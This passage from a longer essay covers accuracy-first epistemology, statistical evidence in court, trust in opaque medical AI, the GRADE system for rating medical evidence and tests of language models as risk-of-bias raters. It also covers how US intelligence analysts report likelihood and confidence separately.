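Accuracy-first epistemologists try to settle the dispute by deriving the rules of evidence from the aim of being accurate. The founding argument is James Joyce's *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998). Suppose a forecaster is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it won't. If we add the squared errors for both statements, as in the Brier score, the penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Switching to 50% for each would reduce the penalty to 0.50 either way. Joyce showed that for any set of confidence levels that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is certain to be more accurate.

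In *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016), Richard Pettigrew uses the same approach to derive rules about evidence, including a rule that confidence should match known chances. On this view, accuracy is the only basic goal of belief, and we should follow the evidence because that is how to pursue accuracy.

In 2012 Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson objected that Joyce's argument can conflict with the evidence. Suppose the forecaster knows that the chance of rain is 20%, and states 20% confidence in rain and 70% in no rain. These figures total 90% instead of 100%, so at least one has to change. The table compares them with two alternatives.

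| Confidence in rain / no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Average penalty, given a 20% chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 70% | 1.130 | 0.130 | 0.330 |
| 25% / 75% | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| 20% / 80% | 1.280 | 0.080 | 0.320 |

The 25% / 75% forecast beats the original whether or not it rains, but it contradicts the known 20% chance of rain. So does every other forecast that is certain to beat the original, since they all put rain above 20%. The forecast that fits the evidence, 20% / 80%, does worse than the original if it rains. Aiming for accuracy therefore seems to lead the forecaster away from the evidence.

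The usual reply is that Joyce's argument shows only that the original forecast is faulty, not that the forecaster must move to one of the forecasts certain to beat it. No alternative is certain to beat 20% / 80%, which also has the lowest average penalty when we weight rain and dry weather by their known chances (last column). The reply works, but it uses the chance of rain to decide which forecast is more accurate on average. An evidentialist can say that this step already assumes we should respect the evidence. Pettigrew holds that the chances determine how accurate we should expect a forecast to be, so no separate rule is involved.

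Hilary Greaves (2013) described a harder conflict, in which beliefs affect the facts. A visitor to a garden can plainly see one child. Ten more children indoors can read her mind. If she is certain that she sees a child, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, so the best she can do is be 50% confident that each will. Her expected penalty for inaccuracy is then 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten come out. She can predict this perfectly, so her only penalty is 1, for denying what she sees.

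Nobody thinks this belief would be reasonable. Defenders of accuracy reply that beliefs should fit the world as it is, and that improving one's score by changing the world doesn't count. This reply is plausible, but it restricts the pursuit of accuracy just as an evidentialist would want. Feldman and Conee can simply say that the belief does not fit her evidence. They discuss a similar example, in which a sick scientist's groundless belief that he will recover helps him recover and continue his research. They say the belief does some good but is unjustified when he adopts it.

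### A 90% chance and no verdict

The best-known legal example of this question comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who published it in 1977 (the numbers here are rounder than his). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 100 of them have paid. The organizer picks a spectator at random and sues him for the price of a ticket, using only the headcount and ticket sales as evidence. There is a 90% chance that the man did not pay, and a civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely than not. Even so, most people think the organizer should lose. They would feel differently if a witness testified to seeing the man climb the fence, even if there were also a 10% chance that the witness was mistaken.

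A rule aimed only at correct verdicts would favour the organizer, because the court would be wrong about 100 of the 1,000 spectators if it held them all liable and about 900 if it held none liable.

The headcount has the same weakness as the constant assistant. It is perfectly calibrated for this crowd, but it assigns the same 90% probability to people who paid and people who didn't. That is a good reason to prefer a witness, who might be able to tell them apart, but it doesn't explain why a court should accept 90% from a witness and reject 90% from a headcount when no better evidence is available.

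Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) argued that the evidence must have a suitable causal link to what the defendant did. The witness's statement has one because the witness saw the man climb the fence, whereas the headcount would be almost the same whatever he had done. DNA evidence is a harder case for this explanation. The culprit's presence caused the trace at the crime scene, but linking the trace to this defendant depends on a statistic about how few people share the profile.

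David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) focus on what would have happened if the defendant were innocent. The witness would probably not have accused him, but the headcount would still have given 90%. Their test gives the right result for DNA, because an innocent person would probably not have matched. But suppose a camera films a thief, and a corrupt officer would have forged identical footage if the thief had been innocent. The genuine footage fails the test, although it is excellent evidence.

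Martin Smith (2018) proposes that a mistake should call for an explanation. If the witness is wrong, something must have gone wrong, such as poor light or a lie. If the man from the crowd turns out to have paid, no explanation is needed, because 100 people did pay. This proposal works for the genuine film, but a coincidental DNA match would need no special explanation either, and courts have convicted people on little more than a DNA match.

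David Papineau (2021) takes the sceptical view that courts should act on strong statistical evidence, and that they reach fewer correct verdicts when they refuse. None of the three explanations fits every case, which supports this view. But a court also influences how people behave. If it relied on headcounts, a spectator who paid would be just as likely to lose in court as one who climbed the fence, so the threat of a lawsuit would give nobody a reason to buy a ticket. Enoch and colleagues make a similar point about incentives. This effect on incentives is a good reason for a court to reject the headcount, but it does not show that 90% confidence in the man's guilt would be unreasonable.

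Doctors often act on a treatment's success rate among similar patients, and few people object. A treatment decision doesn't blame the patient for anything, so the reluctance to rely on statistics in court may have more to do with blame than with evidence. That reluctance gives little support to the idea that a doctor should ignore an accurate forecast because it is statistical.

### Trusting a machine that gives no reasons

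Durán and his co-authors have adapted reliabilism to computers. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, start from the problem that no person can follow every step of a large computer simulation. They argue that its results deserve trust when the simulation is a reliable process, and call this position computational reliabilism. They name four sources of reliability:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the program does its calculations properly and that its results agree with observations
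- robustness analysis, which examines whether the results hold up when the model's assumptions change
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- the knowledge of the experts who build and use the simulation

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies the position to algorithms more generally. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarizes the version for neural networks, which has three groups of indicators: the technical robustness of the system, its basis in scientific theory and expert assessment, and the social processes through which communities come to accept it.

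People can examine each of these indicators. Unlike Norman, a hospital that does so has evidence about the system, although it may have none about an individual answer. An evidentialist could accept most of this. The social indicator is weaker than the others, because a community can accept an unreliable system. The reference class problem also remains, since a program with an excellent record at one hospital may do badly on another's patients.

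Alex John London makes the best-known case for valuing accuracy over explanation in medicine, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that how lithium stabilizes mood is still uncertain. Because medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete or wrong, he argues, a plausible explanation can be a poor guide, and it is more important to test whether a system performs a specific task accurately. An example from the 1980s gives his argument some support. Doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to save lives, but a large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

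Aspirin differs from Norman's hunches, however, because doctors had plenty of evidence that it relieved pain, even though they did not know the mechanism. London's argument relies on tests to provide such evidence, and it shows that good evidence need not include an explanation of how something works. It is therefore an argument against demanding explanations, not against evidentialism.

A model can also predict past cases accurately without predicting what its users need to know. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because the hospitals had given those patients intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, people could have died. The researchers found the problem because they could read the rule in one of their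 models. Testing the system on real patients might also have revealed it, but by harming them.

Other critics are concerned with what doctors and patients need to make a decision. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch (2021) argue that a doctor who can't say why a system recommends a treatment can't give the patient the information needed for a shared decision. Durán partly agrees. In a 2021 article with Karin Jongsma, he argues that reliability justifies trusting a medical system's results, but is not enough to justify acting on them. The doctor still has to consider what would be good for the patient, who may reasonably refuse a drug because of its side effects even if it has a 70% chance of working.

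A doctor also needs the system's reasons when she disagrees with it. Suppose she thinks the drug won't work because the patient has a rare kidney condition. If the system has usually been right when they disagreed, that is a strong reason to follow it. But if its record includes few patients with this condition, the record is weak evidence about this case. If the system links to the trials it relied on, she can check whether they excluded people with kidney disease.

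## Grading a body of evidence in medicine

A doctor can check the trials behind the assistant's answer using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), an established system for rating medical evidence. Researchers began developing it in 2000, partly because the many existing rating systems caused confusion. More than 120 organizations now use or endorse it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. One is Cochrane, an international network that publishes systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the research on a question.

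### What a grade refers to

The working group defines certainty as how sure one can be that the true effect "lies on one side of a particular threshold, or in a particular range". A grade therefore applies to a specific claim about an effect, and the same trials can justify different grades for different claims.

Some of GRADE's developers published a simplified version, Core GRADE, independently of the working group. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review of randomized trials in which corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation, prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients with pneumonia, with a 95% interval from 6 to 52. The whole interval is above zero, which supports the claim that the drugs prevent some deaths, but part of it is below 10. Reviewers who set the threshold at 10 deaths prevented per 1,000 therefore lower the grade by one level. If they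 decide that even 5 per 1,000 would be important, they don't lower it.

Choosing a threshold means deciding what matters to patients, so two careful reviewers can agree about the trials and still report different grades. *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (2025) reports that the working group now refers to chosen thresholds or ranges because an earlier classification of them confused some users.

Reviewers also grade each outcome separately. In *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) give the example of compression stockings on long flights. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless clots in deep veins has high certainty. For clots in veins near the skin, the certainty is moderate because the confidence interval includes the possibility of no benefit. For swelling, it is low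 because the trials used an unvalidated scale and were not blinded, so the people involved knew who had worn stockings.

### The starting level and the reasons to lower it

The starting level depends on the type of study. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty, because assigning treatment by chance should make the groups alike in other ways. Evidence from other studies starts at low, because patients who chose or received a treatment may already have differed from the rest. Some reviewers assess bias in non-randomized studies with a detailed tool called ROBINS-I. They start the evidence at high but normally take off two levels for the lack of randomization, which brings it down to low.

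Neither of the doctor's first two studies, with 10 and 1,000 patients, had a comparison group. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says reviewers almost always rate such evidence very low, because nobody knows how the patients would have done without the drug. The larger study has much more weight in Keynes's sense, but the extra patients don't improve its grade.

Five kinds of problem can lower a grade, by one level if the problem is serious and by two if it is very serious:

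- Risk of bias means flaws in how researchers ran the studies. In the only trial that one review could use to compare back surgery with other care after a year or more, the surgeons themselves rated the results, knowing who had had surgery. The researchers had also failed to conceal which treatment the next patient would get. Together these flaws cost two levels.
- Inconsistency means that the studies' results differ widely and nobody can explain why. If a drug simply works better in sicker patients, reviewers can grade the two groups separately.
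- Indirectness means that the studies answer a slightly different question. Trials in heart patients with diabetes, for example, are only indirect evidence about heart patients in general.
- Imprecision means that there are too few patients or events to settle the claim. In a review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, the estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Because it included both an important benefit and an important harm, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues recommend taking off two levels.
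- Publication bias means that studies with disappointing results are missing from the literature.

Publication bias is the hardest of these to detect because the evidence for it is missing from the published literature. *Core GRADE 4* describes 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 positive and 36 negative or questionable. Researchers published 37 of the positive trials, but left 22 of the others unpublished and published 11 more as positive. A doctor reading the journals would have found 48 apparently positive trials and 3 others. An AI assistant that accurately summarized those articles would give the same false impression.

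Reviewers can compare the better trials with the worse ones before lowering the grade, because flawed methods do not always distort the result. In another review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day in three well-run trials with 1,288 patients and by 4.4 days in six weaker trials with 359 patients. The reviewers used only the well-run trials and did not lower the grade for bias. In a review of colostrum (early breast milk) for premature babies, the stronger and weaker trials gave similar results, so the reviewers used them all and again did not lower the grade.

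### Reasons to raise it

Certainty can also go up, usually when the evidence comes from non-randomized studies. Reviewers may add one level if a treatment or exposure more than doubles a risk or cuts it by more than half, and two levels if it raises the risk more than fivefold or cuts it to less than a fifth. Hidden differences between groups seldom produce effects that large. The odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which is enough for one extra level.

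Reviewers can also raise the grade when the effect grows with the dose. This pattern can mislead. Several studies linked heavier coffee drinking to more pancreatic cancer, but heavy coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the actual cause. Cochrane's guidance, unlike Core GRADE, also allows reviewers to raise the grade when the likely biases would have hidden an effect that the studies found anyway.

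A study with no comparison group can occasionally provide high-certainty evidence. Among more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforated bowel within 30 days. Bowels rarely perforate on their own, so the colonoscopy almost certainly caused these injuries. If 700 of 1,000 patients recover after taking a drug, that is weaker evidence that the drug works, because many of them might have recovered anyway.

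### Four levels and their wording

The result is one of four levels, each with recommended wording. *Core GRADE 2* gives these sentences:

| Certainty | Claim that there is a benefit | Claim that the benefit is important |
|---|---|---|
| High | Treatment has a benefit | Treatment has an important benefit |
| Moderate | Treatment likely has a benefit | Treatment likely has an important benefit |
| Low | Treatment may have a benefit | Treatment may have an important benefit |
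| Very low | We are very uncertain about whether treatment has a benefit | The same sentence |

Cochrane's examples use "probably" where Core GRADE uses "likely". In everyday speech both words express a probability, but here they stand for a grade of the evidence, and the guidance gives no percentage for either. When an assistant says a drug "probably" works, a doctor can't tell from the word alone whether it is repeating a Cochrane reviewer's rating or just hedging.

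The wording meant to report the grade can also influence it. Guyatt and colleagues advise reviewers who are unsure whether to take off one level or two for imprecision to consider whether "likely" or "may" is the better message.

### One outcome from trials to grade

Antibiotics often give children diarrhoea, and probiotics (supplements of live bacteria) might prevent it. The handbook chapter by Schünemann and colleagues summarizes trials that tested this. Seven randomized trials included 1,474 children under five. Diarrhoea affected about 22% of the children without probiotics and 9% of those who took them. The risk ratio, which is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it, was 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.55.

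Because the trials were randomized, the evidence starts with a grade of high. The reviewers lowered the grade one level for risk of bias because the trials had lost track of many of the children. They found no reason to lower it for inconsistency, indirectness or publication bias. They also did not lower it for imprecision, since even the least favourable end of the interval is a large benefit. The final grade is moderate, and the reviewers state in the summary that probiotics probably decrease the incidence of diarrhoea.

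In children over five, four trials with 624 participants gave a risk ratio of 0.81. The interval ran from 0.53 to 1.21, from a large benefit to some harm. The reviewers lowered the certainty one level for risk of bias and another for imprecision, so they rated it low and wrote that probiotics "may" help.

The grade for the younger children is less secure than it looks. A 59% reduction in risk is unusually large for a randomized trial, and later trials often fail to confirm early results of that size. Under *Core GRADE 2*, reviewers therefore check whether the trials together include as many patients as researchers would plan for a single trial of a modest effect. With a 22.3% risk of diarrhoea, a standard calculation (a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction) shows that such a trial would need about 1,580 children, slightly more than the 1,474 in these trials.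 Reviewers who applied this rule would reduce the grade to low and change "probably" to "may".

### Scoring grades as forecasts

A high grade implies that the estimate is close to the truth, so new trials shouldn't change it much. Earlier definitions stated this prediction explicitly. According to a table in *Evidence-based medicine*, evidence was high quality if "further research is not likely to change our confidence in the effect estimate". Researchers can check such predictions against later trials, just as they check a forecaster's stated confidence against outcomes.

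In *Grades for quality of evidence were associated with distinct likelihoods*, Gartlehner, Sommer and colleagues (2015) first asked people who produce and use systematic reviews how often they expected estimates at each grade to remain stable. The respondents expected at least 86% of high-certainty estimates to remain stable, but no more than 60% of low-certainty estimates and 33% of very-low-certainty ones.

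*Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) tested these expectations on 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated high, each containing more than eight randomized trials. A researcher put the trials in order of publication and cut them off at earlier points, such as after the first four or six, which produced 160 partial bodies of evidence. Two reviewers from a group of thirteen professionals graded each one without knowing the final results. An estimate counted as stable if it was similar in size to the estimate from the full set of trials and its statistical significance had not changed. The researchers used three definitions of "similar".

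Only 71% to 76% of the estimates that the reviewers rated high were stable, depending on the definition. Even on the strictest definition, 54% of the estimates rated very low were stable. Gartlehner and colleagues measured discrimination with the concordance index, which is the probability that a stable estimate had a higher grade than an unstable one, counting ties as half. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the same as AUROC. The index was between 0.56 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance.

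Some of the mismatch came from the experts' expectations. When the researchers used the most favourable figure in each expected range, calibration became satisfactory on two of the three definitions. But this relabelling did not improve discrimination, just as it did not for the overconfident assistant.

This experiment was in one way a hard test for GRADE. Every body of evidence eventually received a high grade, so the early trials were probably better run than most trials that reviewers rate low. Low grades in this sample may mainly reflect small numbers of patients, and the results of small but well-run trials can easily be right. The test was also lenient, because the final estimate included the early trials and so had to resemble them somewhat.

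Some of the final high grades may also have been too generous. In *Increased risks of false-positive or false-negative findings are common*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Gartlehner and colleagues examined 100 outcomes that Cochrane reviewers had rated high. In 38 of them, they found an increased risk that chance had produced a misleading result. They regraded these 38 and concluded that about 28 (74%) should not have been rated high under the existing rules. Part of the problem is therefore how reviewers apply GRADE, but a doctor who reads a published grade relies on both the reviewers and the rules.

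### Original reviews and their updates

Comparing Cochrane reviews with their own later updates avoids cutting up the evidence artificially. In 2022, Djulbegovic and other colleagues published such a comparison and found that low grades changed more often than high ones, but that effect sizes did not differ systematically between low-quality and high-quality evidence. In 2024, Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, compared 150 reviews with updates that included new data. They counted how often the effect kept the same direction and level of statistical significance:

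| Original certainty | Reviews | Unchanged after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| Moderate | 45 | 34 (76%) |
| Low | 48 | 31 (65%) |
| Very low | 28 | 21 (75%) |

High-certainty estimates were the most stable, typically changing by a factor of only 1.06, compared with 1.12 to 1.33 for the lower grades. But very-low-certainty estimates were about as stable as moderate-certainty ones. The concordance index, calculated from the counts in the table, is 0.60, only a little better than in the 2015 experiment. A scale with two levels, "high" and "not high", would score 0.59, so the distinctions between the three lower grades add almost nothing to the score.

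The number of problems reviewers had found was somewhat more informative. Results did not change in 93.2% of reviews with no problems, 74.5% with one, 68.2% with two and 61.5% with three. A reader might therefore learn more from the list of problems than from the grade.

A stable estimate isn't necessarily reliable, however. When a review already includes thousands of patients, a small new trial can hardly change the pooled estimate. When a review includes only a few tiny trials and finds no significant effect, adding another tiny trial often leaves the result non-significant, which the definition counts as stable. This may help explain why evidence graded very low did so well.

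### Reasons instead of forecasts

Defenders of GRADE can reply that a grade is supposed to help people make decisions, not to predict what future trials will find. The GRADE Working Group hopes that explicit judgments will prevent errors, make criticism easier and improve communication. Reviewers have to explain why they lowered a grade, so readers can disagree with the reason. *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates*, by Evans, Gartlehner and colleagues, the team behind the 2015 experiment, similarly concludes that GRADE is suitable for conveying uncertainty to users, even though its grades predicted stability poorly and seemed generally too low.

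This defence works well for the reasons behind a grade. A doctor can use a note that the trials excluded patients like hers, whether or not the grade predicts anything. If the note says the trials were too small, researchers know what to fix in the next one. A calibrated probability of 70% would not include either piece of information.

It works less well for the grade itself. The working group defines a grade as an expression of certainty about where the true effect lies, so its accuracy matters. Decisions also depend on that accuracy. In the working group's example, doctors are likely to act differently depending on whether they find the evidence that blood thinners prevent strokes convincing, which makes sense only if convincing evidence is right more often. The 2024 comparison supports treating high-certainty evidence differently from the rest, but gives little support for treating moderate-certainty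 evidence differently from very-low-certainty evidence.

A stronger reply is that trials can agree and all be wrong. If the patients in every trial of a painkiller know who got the drug, their hopes may inflate every result. The estimate would be stable, but reviewers would still be right to lower the grade. Neither the 2015 experiment nor the 2024 comparison could detect such a shared error, because both compared early trials with combined results that included more trials of the same treatment. A better test would compare low-graded estimates with later trials that avoided the suspected flaw.

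Until someone does this on a large scale, reviewers have to guess how much each flaw should count. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt and colleagues ask how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias, and answer, "We do not know the answer and are unlikely ever to know." A doctor can find all the reasons for a grade sensible without learning how often treatments with that grade turn out to work.

### How far raters agree

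A published grade also depends on who assigned it. In the 2015 experiment, agreement between two reviewers grading the same evidence was moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. More practice might improve it, since six of the thirteen reviewers had used GRADE in five reviews or fewer.

Some disagreement arises because the rules leave choices to reviewers. Reviewers use a checklist of possible flaws to decide whether a study as a whole is at high risk of bias. *Core GRADE 4* describes three reviews that set different thresholds for that rating: one flaw, two out of seven, and three out of eight. The same study could therefore be rated at high risk in one review but not in another. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two flaws reasonable and ask reviewers to state and explain their choice.

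Cochrane recommends that two people grade the evidence independently and then agree on any reasons to lower the grade. This should catch careless mistakes, but readers see only the agreed grade, so they can't tell whether both reviewers chose "moderate" immediately or one of them argued for "very low".

Agreement about the risk of bias in individual trials varies even more. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier studies, human reviewers agreed in 16% to 81% of cases. Human ratings are therefore an unreliable standard for testing a language model.

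### Language models as raters

Rose and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 75 trials, each from a different Cochrane review. They gave the model each trial's methods section and asked it to rate the risk of bias as low, unclear or high. Its overall rating matched the Cochrane reviewers' in 50.7% of trials, compared with 37.1% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.215, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was higher, at 78.7%, on whether the researchers had randomized patients properly.

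The reviewers had rated 53 of the 75 trials as high risk, so a program that always answered "high" would have matched them on 71% of the trials. Like the constant assistant, it could not have told good trials from bad ones, and its kappa would have been zero. GPT-4o could tell them apart to some extent, but it was too lenient. It rated 24 trials as low risk, and the reviewers had rated half of those as high risk. In a GRADE assessment, such errors would leave the certainty rating too high.

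Human reviewers can also consult the full article, the protocol and other documents, which may explain part of the disagreement. But when Rose and colleagues gave the model the same text a second time, it repeated its overall rating in only 74.7% of cases.

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 trials using RoB 2, a newer Cochrane tool. The tool breaks each judgment into specific questions, such as whether the people measuring the outcome knew who had received the treatment, and gives rules for combining the answers. Half of the assessments concerned the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and the other half concerned the effect of actually following it.

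The model's overall rating matched Cochrane's in 57.5% of cases for trials about being assigned a treatment and 70% for trials about following it. It did better on the tool's specific questions, where it agreed with three trained reviewers 83.2% of the time on average. When the researchers applied the tool's rules to those answers instead of asking the model for an overall rating, agreement with Cochrane rose from 70% to 90% for the trials about following treatment, but by at most five percentage points for the trials about assignment.

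These percentages are also no better than a constant answer would have scored. Nearly all the trials about following the treatment were at high risk of bias, so answering "high" every time would have done at least as well as the improved 90%. Cochrane had rated 12 of the 20 assignment trials as raising "some concerns", so always giving that answer would have scored 60%, slightly better than the model's 57.5%.

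In one case, the model correctly found that an independent psychologist had produced the random list with a spreadsheet function, but then answered that the article gave no information about randomization. In other cases, it confused the number of patients who entered the trial with the number who finished, so it miscalculated how many had dropped out. A person can check both kinds of mistake quickly if the model quotes the passage it relied on. That could save a lot of work, because the model took 1.9 minutes per trial and the reviewers took 31.5.

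Both models date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so these error rates are a poor guide to what AI can do now. Even a model that judged the risk of bias perfectly would complete only one part of a GRADE rating. Checking imprecision is mostly arithmetic once someone has chosen a threshold. But judging indirectness requires knowing which patients the answer is for, and judging publication bias requires looking for trials that may be missing.

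The working group also requires reviewers to base their grades on a systematic review and to describe how they found the evidence. An assistant that retrieves two trials and labels them "moderate certainty" hasn't met that requirement, however well it has read them. If it finds a recent Cochrane review that answers the doctor's question, it would do better to report that review's grade and the reasons for it.

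## Reporting likelihood and evidence on separate scales

A GRADE rating describes the evidence for a treatment but gives no probability that the treatment works. US intelligence analysts report on both. Their rules come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, analysts should explain how likely an event is and how much confidence they have in the basis for that judgment. For likelihood, they choose from fixed terms:

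| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence depends on the logic of the argument, the amount and quality of the source material, and how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts must not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. Instead of writing that they have "low confidence that the government will probably fall this year", they may write that it will probably fall this year, and then say in a separate sentence that they have low confidence in this judgment because it comes from one source.

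The directive gives numbers for the likelihood terms but does not define the confidence levels. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) quotes definitions from a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran, a type of report that is the agencies' most authoritative joint assessment. High confidence means the information is high-quality. Moderate confidence means it is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means it is "too fragmented or poorly corroborated to make solid analytic inferences". Unlike GRADE, this scheme has no starting level and no list of reasons for raising or lowering the level.

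### The Iraq estimate

The rule grew out of the failure of an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, which stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs, and expanding some of them. The United States invaded in 2003, and the search for weapons of mass destruction found none. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that "high confidence" could have meant either that the claim was 90% likely to be true or that it was about 60% likely and most analysts agreed on that estimate, but hardly anyone asked at the time which was meant.

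The claim about nuclear weapons relied heavily on circumstantial evidence, which analysts interpreted in light of Saddam Hussein's past behaviour. A Senate committee concluded that the agencies "did not accurately or adequately explain to policymakers the uncertainties behind the judgments" (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). Michael Morell, later the CIA's deputy director, wrote that the analysts' biggest mistake was failing to ask rigorously how confident they were, rather than reaching the wrong conclusion.

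The National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper it wrote in 2019, traces how the agencies came to separate likelihood from confidence. In 2004 Congress ordered them to check whether their reports expressed uncertainty properly. The 2007 version of Directive 203 required analysts to state and explain their confidence, but agencies disagreed about the criteria. Senior readers complained that statements combining likelihood and confidence were confusing, so a deputy director told analysts in 2013 to separate the two, and the 2015 version of the directive made this a general rule.

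Although the 2007 Iran estimate explained the difference between likelihood and confidence, it used "confidence" 19 times to say how probable something was, by Friedman and Zeckhauser's count. It never gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same judgment. When it stated with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program, readers could not tell whether the analysts thought this was 95% likely, or thought it was only 70% likely but had excellent sources.

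### Three components of confidence

In their later article on analytic confidence, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a single confidence level mixes three things that matter for different reasons. They define all three using "second-order uncertainty", or uncertainty about the right probability. For example, an analyst who says 70% may think 60% and 80% are also defensible.

**Reliability of available evidence** is the extent to which a judgment comes from information about the case rather than from the analyst's prior assumptions. Friedman and Zeckhauser would quantify it by comparing the analyst's conclusion with the one she would have reached if she had started with no opinion.

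The doctor's estimate for the drug that helped 7 of 10 patients depends heavily on her starting assumptions. If she expected a success rate of 30%, as firmly as if she had already seen the drug help 6 of 20 patients, her estimate after the study is 13 out of 30, or 43%. If she started by treating every success rate as equally plausible, it is 67%. After the study in which a drug helped 700 of 1,000 patients, the same two assumptions give estimates of 69% and 70%.

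This measure takes the data at face value, however, so it misses flaws such as the lack of a comparison group in both studies.

In standard decision theory, the quality of the evidence has no separate effect on a choice, because the probability already reflects it. But the quality of the evidence does affect whether someone can justify the choice to the people it may harm. For example, a court should not convict someone based on a stereotype, even if the jurors feel certain.

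The **range of reasonable opinion** is the spread of probabilities that informed people could defend, and an analyst can express it as an interval. The range can be narrow despite little evidence if everyone shares the same strong assumption, or wide despite plenty of evidence, as when climate scientists get different answers from rigorous simulations that use different models. A wide range makes a decision harder to defend politically and gives a leader reason to ask why the experts disagree.

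**Responsiveness to new information** is how much the estimate is likely to change with further study. It resembles weight in Keynes's sense, but it also depends on what new evidence is within reach. An analyst can quantify it by listing the estimates she might hold at a later date and the chance of each. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, give three versions of a 70% estimate. The last column adds the standard deviation of the possible estimates, as a measure of how far they might move:

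| Situation | Possible estimates in a month's time | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| No new information expected | 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 8 points |
| Some information expected | 80% (chance 75%), 50% (chance 20%) or 0% (chance 5%) | 20 points |
| Possibly decisive information expected | 70% (chance 50%), 100% (chance 35%) or 0% (chance 15%) | 32 points |

The average future estimate has to be 70% in every row, since an analyst who expects to raise her estimate later should raise it now. But the case for waiting is much stronger in the bottom row than in the top one.

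### Al-Kibar

In 2007 US intelligence agencies obtained dozens of photographs of a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript of a press briefing, lists the four conclusions that officials gave President George W. Bush:

| Conclusion | Confidence in 2007 |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor. | High |
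| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear activities. | High |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor. | Medium |
| The reactor was meant to produce fuel for nuclear weapons. | Low |

The officials believed all four. They reached the last one by elimination, because no power lines led from the building, the reactor was poorly suited to research, and they could think of no other use for the plutonium it would make. But they had found no plant for extracting the plutonium and no work on a weapon. One official told reporters that a low confidence level only distinguished conclusions without a large body of evidence from those with one, and did not mean "more or less sure".

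Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, described his conversation with Bush in a memoir that Friedman and Zeckhauser quote. Hayden told Bush that the reactor was of course part of a weapons program, but that he could report this only with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy of preemption required an imminent threat, which was very difficult to justify with low confidence, and said, "We will not strike the facility."

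A single scale would have served Bush badly. "Almost certainly" alone would have hidden how much of the judgment was inference, as in the Iraq estimate, while "low confidence" alone would have suggested that the analysts had doubts. With both, he could believe the conclusion and still decide he could not defend an attack based on it. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that he also had reason to hold back because analysts thought Syria was years from producing weapons-grade material, so they could go on gathering information. Israel exchanged intelligence about the site with the United States but regarded the reactor as a threat to its existence, and destroyed the building that September.

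The label still confused people. At the briefing, a reporter asked whether the United States had told Israel it had low confidence that the reactor was for weapons, and the officials had to explain the term again. The next day, The Washington Times (2008) reported that the missing extraction plant gave US officials and independent analysts "little confidence that the facility was meant for weapons development".

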